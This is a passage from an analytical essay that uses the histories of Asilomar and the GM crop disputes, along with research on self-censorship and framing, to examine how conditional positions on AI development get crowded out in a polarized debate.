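Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Berg's committee asked researchers to voluntarily pause experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new abilities to make toxins. The voluntary pause also covered joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Other genetic research continued.

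In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of the research should go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of precaution.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
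|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, no visitors, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from warm-blooded animals in bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that survive poorly outside the laboratory |
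| High | Making a virulent germ resistant to another useful antibiotic | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste |

Scientists were still to defer the most dangerous experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs or genes for toxins.

Biologists could meet most of these conditions themselves, unlike the California utilities, which had to wait for a waste repository. Participants expected specially weakened bacteria to make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude", and they agreed to share such bacteria freely. They also called their rules provisional and wanted to start with the strictest protection, then meet regularly to revise it.

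Officials later loosened the guidelines. According to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, the 1975 fears of monstrous microbes appear to have been greatly overstated. Scientists learned how small the danger was partly by doing the research under containment, which weakens the argument an accelerationist could make that the pause was unnecessary.

A small group made the agreement, and Cobb points out that even most molecular biologists were not involved. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, never discussed genetic engineering in public at the time. He stayed away because he thought he had no talent for political questions and was interested in other research. His private view fell between the two extremes. He would have been reluctant to put genes from Berg's virus into *E. coli*, but would have risked genes from fruit flies. The immunologist Niels Jerne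 was invited to join the organising committee but did not, for unknown reasons. Matthew Meselson, who campaigned against biological weapons, was also absent, and Cobb thinks he would have helped the meeting understand that threat.

The participants also discussed a narrow question. When Berg described his plans to students in Sicily in 1971, they wanted to argue about the ethics of engineering human beings, but he would have preferred to discuss health hazards. Shortly before Asilomar, a man from Wisconsin asked Berg in a letter about public discussion of these wider issues, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*. A meeting that included the letter's writer might not have reached agreement in four days. But the agreement covered laboratories, and the participants warned that large-scale use in agriculture might cause serious problems later.

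### How crops became a for-or-against question in Europe

In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Two weeks later the European Commission authorised imports of a soya bean that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller Roundup. The first shipments arrived in November, and Greenpeace launched a campaign against GM food across Europe.

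In December the Commission decided to authorise an insect-resistant maize, although France was the only member state willing to vote for it. Austria, Luxembourg and Italy banned the maize within three months, though Italy soon lifted its ban. Ministers who disliked the decision had lost control of it, so they had reason to be angry about the procedure whatever they thought of the maize.

In *Fighting for the Future of Food*, a study of both the campaigners and the companies, the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro describe how a small group of activists changed public opinion and closed markets to GM products. Supermarkets were a good target because they compete for customers and can easily change suppliers. The first GM crops mainly helped farmers, so British shoppers gained little from them and supermarkets lost little by dropping them. The Iceland chain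 removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998, and most of its large competitors followed within about a year.

Monsanto responded with newspaper advertisements in Britain in 1998. The following year its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, admitted to a Greenpeace conference that the company had probably antagonised more people than it had persuaded. Schurman and Munro (2010), in *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies*, argue that the industry's "overselling" was a political mistake that gave its opponents an opportunity. They attribute it to the industry's *lifeworld*, their term for the assumptions shared by people who work together. Scientists' excitement spread to managers, who had invested millions and marketed the seeds like any other new product. Activists had their own lifeworld, in which the same inventions looked dangerous. By the late 1990s some of the largest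 companies were cutting their investment in agriculture or selling their agricultural divisions.

Schurman and Munro also refuse to say whether their book is for or against biotechnology. They think such labels reinforce the polarization and hide people's reasons for their views. Some activists objected to patents on seeds or to lax regulators, so a safer plant would not have satisfied them.

### The moratorium and its condition

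In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to block new approvals until the European Union had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. After approving a GM product in October 1998, the Commission approved no more for over five years. No law established this pause, so it became known as the *de facto* moratorium.

The EU met the five governments' condition in 2003, when it adopted rules on labelling and traceability. In May 2004 the Commission approved imports of a GM sweetcorn, although four of the five, Denmark, France, Greece and Luxembourg, voted against it. They may have had honest doubts about the sweetcorn itself, since a labelling rule does not prove that a plant is safe. But a company that had waited five years for the condition to be met could reasonably feel that these governments had never meant it.

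The EU has since decided case by case. Ministers often fail to reach a sufficient majority for or against a product, and the Commission then decides. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the cultivation of crops it had approved, and most did so in all or part of their territory. The EU continued to import GM animal feed, but its farmers grew hardly any GM crops.

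### Citizens who were neither for nor against

*Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) examined what ordinary people thought during the dispute. It drew on 55 group discussions held between September 1998 and October 1999 with 432 people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The groups included churchgoers, unemployed people, young professionals and people with a scientific education, and as far as possible excluded anyone who worked in farming or biotechnology.

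Most participants had no fixed opinion for or against GM crops. Marris and colleagues describe ambivalence as "the overwhelming feeling expressed". People liked some of the promised benefits, such as using less pesticide, but doubted that companies would deliver them. They asked who had decided to develop the crops, who would profit, whether regulators could stand up to large firms, and who would take responsibility if something went wrong. They didn't demand zero risk. They assumed that scientists could not foresee everything, and distrusted officials who denied it. They regarded labelling as a minimum requirement.

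The researchers also interviewed people involved in the controversy and studied their documents. Many of these people believed that the public was simply "for" or "against" GM crops, which the researchers list as one of ten myths. The mistake resembles perceived polarization, because the participants imagined that everyone else was as divided as they were.

The study's timing happened to make it a test of whether a two-sided public dispute pushes people into camps. Marris and colleagues had chosen France because it had no public controversy and Germany because it had the most intense one. Then the dispute broke out in France and Britain, while Germany stayed fairly quiet. People used much the same arguments in all five countries, and these arguments did not change fundamentally as the controversy intensified.

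This is good evidence that ambivalent opinions can survive a polarized debate, but it has limits. Each round used different kinds of people, so the researchers could not follow individuals from 1998 to 1999. All the Spanish groups were in Catalonia and all the German ones in Baden-Württemberg. A discussion of two hours or more may also bring out doubts that people would ignore when shopping or voting.

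A survey from November 1999 seems to contradict them. *Biotechnology and the European public* reports that Europeans had become increasingly opposed to GM food, although they still supported medical uses of biotechnology. But a shopper who sees no benefit in GM food and has unanswered questions about it may well tell a pollster she is against it. She might change her answer if somebody answered those questions. To find out, the pollster would need to ask what would change her mind.

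### Opponents who would accept no evidence

Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed Americans about GM food in 2016. They classified opponents as *moral absolutists* if they wanted to prohibit it however large its benefits and however small its risks. About 64% of the sample opposed GM food, and roughly 70% of those opponents were absolutists, which is about 45% of everyone surveyed. A conditional proposal can't win over absolutists, so advocates of safety testing or labelling would have had to find their support among the other 55%.

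The figure may be much too high. According to *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a later series of studies suggests that most of these supposed absolutists did not understand the key question or couldn't give a valid answer to it. Respondents had to imagine a GM food with huge benefits and tiny risks. Someone may answer "prohibit it anyway" because she doesn't believe such a food could exist. She would then count as an absolutist even though her opposition depends entirely on the risks.

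In *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023) put matching questions to opponents and supporters of GM plants. Their preregistered survey covered 636 Germans, representative by age, gender, income and education. One statement shown to opponents was that approving GM plants on a restricted basis is "just as wrong as unrestricted approval", and the matching statement for supporters was that a partial ban is just as wrong as a complete one. Agreeing with either statement means rejecting a compromise as such, which makes these items unusually relevant to conditional positions.

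Opponents were significantly more absolutist than supporters and more willing to donate to their cause, which suggests that the two sides of a dispute can differ in how open they are to compromise. However, Jauernig and colleagues also used a version of the disputed question about benefits and risks. And they first asked people to place themselves on a six-point scale with no midpoint, then gave the opponents' questionnaire to those who chose the lower three points and the supporters' questionnaire to those who chose the upper three. Many of the ambivalent people in the group discussions would have had to choose a side before they could start the questionnaire.

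### Confidence and knowledge

In 2019, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported on surveys in the United States, France and Germany. Participants rated their opposition to GM food and their understanding of it, then took a true-or-false science test. One of the false statements was that ordinary tomatoes have no genes. The more extreme participants' opposition, the lower they tended to score and the better they thought they understood GM food.

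Later research partly supports this. In *Public attitudes toward genetic modification in dairy cattle*, about 21% of the people who were most confident in their knowledge were extremely negative, compared with 10–14% of less confident people. Among those who read about making cattle resistant to disease, people who knew more were more favourable. In *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023) found high confidence among both strong supporters and strong critics of science. The supporters also did well on questions about science, so their confidence was better justified.

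The main weakness of this research is that it measures knowledge with a textbook test on genes, which does not show whether someone knows how regulators handled BSE or who owns a seed patent. In the European group discussions, most people knew little about genetic techniques, but few of their concerns rested on false beliefs about them. They mostly reasoned from the past behaviour of companies and governments, and the groups with a scientific education used much the same arguments as the others. Teaching an American with extreme views that ordinary tomatoes have genes would correct a mistake, but it would not tell a French retiree who pays for the damage.

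None of these studies measured who speaks up, but if confident people also speak up more often, those at the extremes will dominate a public argument even when most people are somewhere in between.

### What happened to the middle positions

Labelling became law but had much less effect in shops. The EU required labels on some GM foods from 1997 and extended the rules in 2003, but supermarkets had already removed most of the products, so European shoppers rarely had a labelled GM food to choose or refuse. From 1996 two British chains had sold a paste made from GM tomatoes, which was close to what the people in the group discussions had asked for. The tins were clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary paste for the same weight, and at first outsold it. The chains withdrew the paste in 1999 under pressure from the campaign, when they were promising customers food without GM ingredients.

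Co-existence rules let GM, conventional and organic farmers work near each other, for example by keeping a minimum distance between fields. Farmers don't have to agree about the technology, but the chosen distance can decide the dispute. A 25-metre minimum keeps other maize off about 0.2 hectares around a very small plot of GM maize. An 800-metre minimum keeps it off about 200 hectares, because the area grows with the square of the distance. In a region of small farms, the 800-metre minimum would in practice be a ban on GM maize.

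Greenpeace opposed Golden Rice even though no company needed to profit from it. The biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the crop in 2000. It contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and they meant it for poor countries where vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children. Public and charitable bodies paid for much of the work, and poor farmers were to pay no licence fee. In 2016, 110 Nobel laureates asked Greenpeace in a letter to end its opposition and used the phrase "crime against humanity", as Jauernig and colleagues report.

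The laureates blamed activists for the delay to Golden Rice, and strict rules for GM crops did slow the work. But the first version of the rice contained too little beta-carotene, and a later one yielded poorly in field trials. The Philippines approved cultivation in 2021. In April 2024 a court there revoked the permit until officials could prove that the rice was safe and that they had followed the law.

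Golden Rice became part of the wider dispute over GM crops even though it was publicly funded. Participants in the European group discussions had seen companies' claims that GM crops would "feed the world" as a marketing ploy. Golden Rice had a better claim to that purpose, but by 2000 it had to overcome a suspicion that others had created.

### Europe's new rules of 2026

Another proposal was to regulate plants by their traits instead of by the method that produced them. The EU's 2001 law regulated them by method, covering any plant made by genetic modification. Scientists later developed gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law also covered gene-edited organisms. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and the EU adopted them on 17 June 2026. They came into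 force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from July 2028.

The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains how the law divides these plants into two categories:

- *Category 1* is for plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. After officials have verified this, farmers can grow them like ordinary crops.
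- *Category 2* is for plants with more complex changes. They still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the older rules, and member states may ban their cultivation.

Parliament insisted on an exception, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides can't enter Category 1, however small the genetic change. The exception depends on the trait, but the method still matters, because these rules don't apply to a breeder who produces the same weedkiller tolerance by conventional crossing.

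The EU law includes nearly every middle position from the 1990s. Category 1 seed must carry a label, though food made from it generally need not. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category, but they won't lose their organic status over unavoidable traces. Companies must declare relevant patents. Brunton (2026), in *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*, written for British farming unions, adds that every member state must now adopt co-existence measures. England's 2023 law is simpler. Its only test is whether a plant or animal could have arisen naturally or by traditional breeding, and it requires no labels on food.

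People on both sides still described the vote as a victory or a defeat. Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through Parliament, called it "a historic victory" for farmers. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried a statement that Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders". A reporter who quoted only these reactions would leave out most of what the law contains. But the compromise came 25 years after the 2001 law, and supporters of GM crops can fairly object that researchers and companies left Europe in the meantime.

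### A bitter American dispute without party camps

American farmers adopted GM crops quickly, and by the 2010s more than 90% of the country's soya was genetically modified. Opponents called the products "Frankenfood" and treated Monsanto as a villain, while supporters accused the opponents of hating science. In 2012, Californians rejected mandatory labels for GM food by 51% to 49%. Food and seed companies had spent about $46 million against the measure, roughly five times what its supporters spent.

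Yet the two parties' supporters had nearly identical views on GM food. In 2016 the Pew Research Center found that 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought it was worse for people's health than other food. That year Congress passed a national labelling law with votes from both parties. Barack Obama signed it, Donald Trump's administration wrote the rules, and they became mandatory under Joe Biden. Many campaigners for labels disliked the law because it overrode a stricter one in Vermont.

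Zaller's theory of elite cues suggests why the parties did not divide. Presidents of both parties and many members of Congress from farming states supported the technology, so voters who disliked GM food had no party leader to follow and no opposing party to blame. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who helped sue Monsanto over its weedkiller, began his 2024 presidential campaign as a Democrat and later became health secretary in a Republican administration.

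Hostility between camps and division between parties therefore need separate explanations. Campaigners and companies can create hostility by insulting each other, whereas parties usually divide when their leaders send opposite signals. Comparing only Republicans with Democrats would have shown almost no conflict over GM food, even though many opponents considered it morally wrong. Similarly, the near-unanimous Senate vote to keep state AI laws is weak evidence that accelerationists and doomers dislike each other any less. Insults such as "decel" don't make it inevitable that voters will divide by party, and a clear order from a party leader is more likely to divide them.

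## How a two-sided debate could silence conditional positions

The Europeans who discussed GM crops in 1998 and 1999 kept their mixed opinions during a polarized dispute. But people can keep an opinion and stop voicing it, and politicians and reporters can't respond to opinions they never hear. Someone who wants AI companies to pause only if a model fails a test might stay silent because listeners suspect her motives, she thinks few people agree with her, her own side punishes doubts, or nobody offers her position as an option. Researchers have studied these possibilities in other disputes, and have also found reasons why a fight between two extremes might help the people in between.

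### Suspicion about motives

If someone says "pause if the next model fails a safety test", an accelerationist may suspect that she wants a ban and would choose a test no model could pass. If she says "build the safeguards, then go ahead", a campaigner for a pause may suspect that the safeguards are an excuse to keep racing. These suspicions are sometimes correct. One supporter of California's Proposition 15 would have opposed even completely safe nuclear plants, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not.

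Suppose 100 people take part in a debate. Fifty sincerely hold the conditional position, and the other 50 want to stop AI whatever the tests show. All 50 sincere people say "pause if", and so do 30 of the others, because it sounds more reasonable than "stop". A listener then hears "pause if" from 80 people, and the chance that any one of them wants to stop AI regardless is 30/80, or 37.5%.

Some sincere people will dislike being under suspicion and go quiet. If only 40% of them still speak, the listener hears "pause if" from 20 sincere people and 30 disguised stoppers, and the chance that a given speaker is a disguised stopper rises to 60%. Nobody has changed their mind and the stoppers are no more dishonest than before, but the added suspicion discourages more sincere people from speaking.

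How far this goes depends on how much suspicion people can bear. Suppose the sincere speakers' tolerance is spread evenly, so that 90% of them would speak at a suspicion of 10%, half at 50%, and so on. If *D* stoppers disguise their view and *n* sincere people speak, the numbers settle when

*n*/50 = 1 − *D*/(*n* + *D*), which gives *n* = 50 − *D*.

Each disguised stopper therefore eventually silences one sincere speaker. With 30 disguised stoppers, 20 sincere people keep talking and the suspicion is 60%. If all 50 stoppers used the disguise, the sincere speakers would gradually disappear. If only 5 did, 45 sincere people would keep talking and the suspicion would be 10%.

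In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, the economist Glenn Loury compared this process to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good because people hoard the more valuable coins and spend the others. Moderates who fear being mistaken for zealots similarly keep their opinions to themselves, and public debate becomes more polarized than the public is. He later wrote in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason* that a candid speaker risks "not only being refuted but being classified".

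The best experiment on such suspicion concerns the American movement to "defund the police". Liberals who opposed it risked looking racist to other liberals. In *Justifying Dissent*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023) showed liberal participants a criminologist's article arguing that having more police officers on the street reduces violent crime. Participants who joined a campaign against defunding could then post a tweet promoting the campaign. Every version of the tweet linked to the article, but only some gave the participant an innocent explanation for her opinion, by implying that she had read the article before joining. The others implied that she had read it afterwards.

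Participants were 11 percentage points more likely to post the tweet when it included the innocent explanation. The researchers then showed the tweets to other people and let them deny the writer a $1 bonus. About 47% denied it when the tweet lacked the explanation, compared with about 40% when the tweet included it. Readers were also more likely to guess that the writer had approved a donation to a pro-Black organisation if the tweet included the explanation. Because all the participants had read the same article, its persuasiveness can't explain the difference.

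This suggests that sincere supporters of a conditional AI policy would speak more freely if they could point to a reason that listeners trust. But Bursztyn and colleagues warn that a reason can fail, or even backfire, when only people with stigmatized opinions tend to read its source. A failed test reported by a government institute might therefore protect a speaker better than the same result from a group that campaigns for a ban. The speaker could also promise in advance to support resuming development after a passed test. She loses little by this promise if she is sincere, so it would help distinguish her from a stopper, who would have to give up what he wants.

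The effect may be much weaker for AI. When the researchers repeated the experiment with less stigmatized causes, the explanation made no difference to how many people posted. Many people would probably rather be seen as doomers than as racists. For employees of AI companies or people seeking investment, however, the wrong label could have serious consequences.

### Fear of isolation

In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a theory she called the *spiral of silence*. It assumes that people fear isolation and constantly judge which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think they are in the minority speak less, so their opinion looks rarer than it is, and still more people who hold it fall silent. Noelle-Neumann tested this by asking Germans whether they would like to talk about a controversial subject if a stranger brought it up on a five-hour train journey.

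Suspicion about their motives can silence even people who know they are in the majority. In a spiral of silence, by contrast, people keep quiet because they believe they are in the minority, even if nobody doubts their motives. If reporters describe AI as a fight between two camps, someone with a conditional view may conclude that almost nobody shares it.

*The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a small average correlation, 0.10, between how much support people thought their opinion had and how willing they were to express it. As a rough illustration, if half of a group felt supported and half of the group spoke, this correlation would mean that 55% of those who felt supported spoke, compared with 45% of the others. The correlation was no weaker online than offline.

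The correlation rose to 0.34 when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues they had experienced directly. In the same illustration, that would be 67% against 33%. People may care more about a neighbour's opinion than a stranger's. The accelerate-or-decelerate frame could therefore affect people in an AI laboratory or a small online community more than the general public, who rarely discuss frontier AI with people whose approval they need.

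Most of these studies measured people only once, so they can't show a spiral, which takes time. Matthes's *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* surveyed the same people three times about unemployment. How much people spoke changed along with the opinion climate, as the theory predicts.

Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, found a larger gap than the average study. They surveyed members of twelve politically oriented Reddit communities and received 439 responses. People who believed they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time, and were half as likely to post as people who believed they were in the majority. The gap may be large partly because the researchers chose topics likely to divide each community. People said they were more willing to share minority opinions in communities they considered diverse. They were less willing in communities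 with stricter moderation, although the researchers had expected the opposite. These are reports of what people would do, and the researchers did not randomly assign them to diverse communities.

People with conditional positions may also misstate them rather than stay silent. Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026), in *Silence and Noise*, surveyed 390 social media users and interviewed 20. They found that those who spoke often adjusted their stated views towards what they thought the group wanted. Someone who wants a pause only after a failed test might just write "pause" when among campaigners. Anyone counting posts would then place that person in the pause camp and miss the condition.

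### Loyalty inside a group

Loury argues that groups use public statements to check whether members share their purposes. A member who shares those purposes but doubts one policy may hide the doubt to avoid looking disloyal. In his example, everyone in a south Florida neighbourhood hates Fidel Castro. A resident who proposed only a study of normal relations with Cuba would seem not to care what the neighbours thought. The study would not commit anyone to a policy, but proposing it would suggest doubt about a question the neighbours consider settled.

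A conditional position on AI can seem disloyal in either camp because it concedes a point to the other. A campaigner who would accept superintelligence after a convincing test accepts that the danger might be solvable, and an accelerationist who would stop after a failed test accepts that speed is negotiable. If these people stay silent out of loyalty, we would expect them to speak more freely to strangers than to their own side.

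Groups can also be harder on their own members than on outsiders. In 1988 the psychologist José Marques and two colleagues asked Belgian students to rate likeable and unlikeable students, some Belgian and some North African. The unlikeable Belgians received the lowest ratings, a pattern psychologists call the *black sheep effect*. An accelerationist who asks for safety tests might anger other accelerationists more than an open doomer would.

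In the police experiment, disapproval of the tweets came mainly from the writers' own side, although only 25% of Democrats privately supported cutting police funding at the time. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that even a vocal minority can silence a majority if it controls which reasons seem respectable. They ran a similar experiment with conservatives who supported deporting illegal immigrants, an opinion that mainly liberals condemn. Having an innocent explanation raised the posting rate by 17 percentage points, so people also worry about what their opponents think of them.

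Some people still defend conditional positions in public. Buterin has defended both acceleration and a soft pause in the same essay, but he is rich and well known, so he risks less by annoying both camps than a junior employee who depends on one of them for a job.

### A limited choice of answers

A conditional position can also disappear even when everyone who holds it is willing to speak. Suppose a 100-member legislature is considering an unconditional pause, full-speed development, and a law that stops development after a failed test.

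| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Pause | Conditional law | Full speed |
| 35 | Full speed | Conditional law | Pause |
| 30 | Conditional law | Divided | Divided |

If the leadership schedules a vote only between a pause and full speed, nobody can vote for the conditional law. If each member may vote for one of the three, the conditional law comes last with 30 votes, even though it would beat either alternative 65 to 35 in a direct contest. A reporter who asks members only for their first choice would describe two large camps with a smaller group between them, and would miss that the conditional law is the only proposal a majority prefers to each of the others.

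Who sets the agenda can matter more here than what anyone thinks or dares to say. But an option left off the ballot can still succeed. Before Scotland's independence referendum in 2014, many Scots wanted more powers for their parliament without leaving the United Kingdom. The British government insisted on a yes-or-no question about independence. When the result looked close, the leaders of the three main British parties promised Scotland extensive new powers if it stayed. Scots voted to stay by 55% to 45%, and a 2016 law gave their parliament much more control over income tax.

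Both sides needed the people in the middle, so one side adopted a version of what those people wanted. Politicians who need a few more votes for an AI bill could similarly add a test to win over the people who want one. They have less reason to add it if they can pass the bill without those people.

### How radicals can help moderates

Radicals may make moderates look more reasonable, or they may damage the whole movement's reputation. Sociologists call both *radical flank effects*. Studies of real movements have given mixed results, partly because cause and effect are hard to separate. For example, radicals may turn to violence because moderates are already winning, and then seem to have caused the moderates' success.

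Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the question in two experiments with 2,772 Americans, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants first read about one group, then about a moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. They varied whether the first group had radical aims, such as ending all use of fossil fuels within a year, and whether it used radical tactics, such as damaging property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

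Radical tactics by the first group increased support for the moderate group. In the climate experiment, that support rose from about 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale, and willingness to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events rose from about 49 to 53. Participants thought the moderates were less radical by comparison and identified with them more. The group that used radical tactics lost support. Radical aims had almost no effect on how participants viewed the moderates and no effect on support for them.

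If the same holds for AI, a group that peacefully demands a permanent ban would do little to make "pause if a test fails" look moderate. Illegal blockades of AI companies might do more. Pause AI could also benefit from having expelled the people who went on to found Stop AI, since Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to gain more when they openly separate themselves from radicals.

The experimental conditions favoured moderates, because participants read about both groups within minutes, which makes a contrast easier to notice, and nobody told them that the groups were really the same. The researchers suggest that opponents who link moderates to radicals could shrink the benefit or reverse it. Accelerationists do this when they call everyone who wants any restriction a "doomer". Radicals are therefore more likely to help people with conditional views if the public can tell the two groups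 apart.

### Competing arguments and the appeal of the middle

Many framing experiments present only one way of looking at an issue. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested what happens when people hear opposing frames. They ran experiments on a plan to limit urban growth and on a hate group's request to hold a rally. In the urban growth experiment, some participants read that the plan would protect open space, some read that it would raise housing costs, and some read both arguments.

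A strong argument on its own moved participants towards its side. Two equally strong opposing arguments largely cancelled out, leaving opinions close to those of participants who had read neither. A strong argument influenced participants more than a weak one, even when they saw the weak one more often. So if most people hear good arguments for both speed and caution, the accelerate-or-decelerate frame may not push them far in either direction, and those who started with a conditional view may keep it.

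When opposing arguments cancel out, they preserve the opinions people already have but don't introduce anyone to an option that neither side mentions. Chong and Druckman measured people's support for or opposition to one proposal, so their results can't show whether a third proposal gained or lost support. Druckman's later work with Peterson and Slothuus also suggests that good arguments influence people less when the political parties are polarized.

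Research on shopping suggests a more hopeful outcome for middle positions. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two cameras, one at about $170 and one at about $240, and they split evenly. When the researchers added a camera at about $470, 57% of a second group chose the $240 model, which was now the middle option. Levendusky and Malhotra's readers also moved towards the middle after reading about polarized voters.

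The accelerate-or-decelerate frame could make a compromise on AI more attractive for the same reason. But the middle of a scale from slow to fast is a medium speed, whatever the test results. That would not satisfy Ana and Ben, who both wanted full speed after a pass and a stop after a failure. People looking for a compromise might therefore prefer pacing to a rule based on tests, unless someone explains why the rule is also a compromise.

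### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi found that talk of extinction does not distract people from present harms. They ran three preregistered survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants in the first and third experiments lived in the United States, and those in the second were divided equally between the United States and Britain.

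The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of the *New York Times*. One group of participants read five items about catastrophic risks from AI, a second read about its immediate risks, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

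Reading about catastrophe made people more likely to think AI could cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same stories changed their opinions of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Opinion of immediate harms | First result | Result when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
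| They would matter a great deal (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it is evidence against the idea of distraction. The drop of 0.42 was very close to significant but did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants consistently thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, argues that concern about one danger of AI generally reinforces concern about others.

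This is good evidence that people can worry about two things at once, but political influence is scarcer than worry. A person can rate both bias and extinction at 9 out of 10, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a legislative committee has time for only a few bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

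Tracing those effects would also be harder. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each causal step in the distraction argument. Investment in AI and talk of extinction both grew after 2022, for example, but ChatGPT could have caused both. Anyone who blames the accelerate-or-decelerate frame for the defeat of a conditional bill has to rule out such common causes too.

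Hoes and Gilardi also varied which risks people read about, not whether a story described two camps. Their participants never had to defend an opinion in front of others, so most of the pressures that might silence a conditional position were absent. In their first two surveys, they asked about petitions or policies, which come closer to political influence, but they tested for distraction only by measuring beliefs about harms.

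### An experiment on the AI labels

Researchers could adapt these methods to test the accelerate-or-decelerate frame directly. They would first ask a large sample how fast AI should advance and what developers should do if a powerful model passes or fails an independent safety test. They could then identify people with conditional views from their answers about the test.

Two weeks later, everyone would read a news story about a company that plans to train a more powerful model. Half would read a version that describes a battle between "doomers" and "accelerationists". The other half would read the same facts and quotations without labels or any mention of camps. Within each half, some randomly chosen readers would also see a paragraph in which someone proposes stopping if the model fails a named test.

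Participants would first write in their own words what should happen, then privately choose between full speed, a pause and the conditional rule, and guess how many others chose each answer. They could then post a short message about their view. The researchers would randomly tell them that its readers were mostly from their own side, mostly opponents or a mixture, and would tell some of them how many people had actually chosen the conditional rule. Other participants would read the messages, guess what each writer privately wanted, and decide whether to deny the writer a small bonus.

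The explanations predict different results for people with conditional views who read about two camps.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Suspicion | Private choices stay the same, fewer people post the condition, and readers more often suspect a hidden wish for a ban or a race |
| Fear of isolation | Posting falls most among people who think few others agree, and recovers when they learn the true number |
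| Loyalty | Posting falls most in front of the writer's own side |
| Limited choice | Fewer people suggest a condition in their own words when the story omits one |
| Appeal of the middle | More people choose the conditional rule |

Researchers would mainly measure what share of people with conditional views post a message that still contains the condition. They would compare it with the shares of people who want a pause and people who want full speed who say so in their posts. If all three groups posted less after reading about two camps, the labels would have made AI an unpleasant subject for everyone rather than crowding out conditional views.

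A survey of this kind can't show how editors and legislators behave. Researchers could give them a similar task by asking editors which of several quotations to print and legislative staff which of several bills deserves a hearing.

The researchers would need to decide in advance the smallest effect that would matter. Suppose they choose three percentage points, and about half of the people with conditional views post their condition after reading the plain story. With about 4,400 such people per version, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop if the labels caused one, and an 80% chance of ruling it out if the labels had no effect. The results would refute the claim that the labels silence individuals if they ruled out a three-point drop in both private choices and public messages, in front of every audience, and if readers of the messages were no more suspicious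 of the writers.

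## What became of the conditional proposals of 2026

Nobody has yet run such an experiment, and the nearest substitute is the events of 2026. That year, employees and chief executives of AI companies made several conditional proposals while reporters and politicians were still sorting people into doomers and accelerationists.

### The request in "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. In that case, they said, society "may need the option to buy time", but competition would stop any company or country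 from slowing down alone.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz thinks the letter's wording helped attract signatures. The drafters separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, and wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown". They also didn't say how bad the worst outcome might be. People could therefore sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act.

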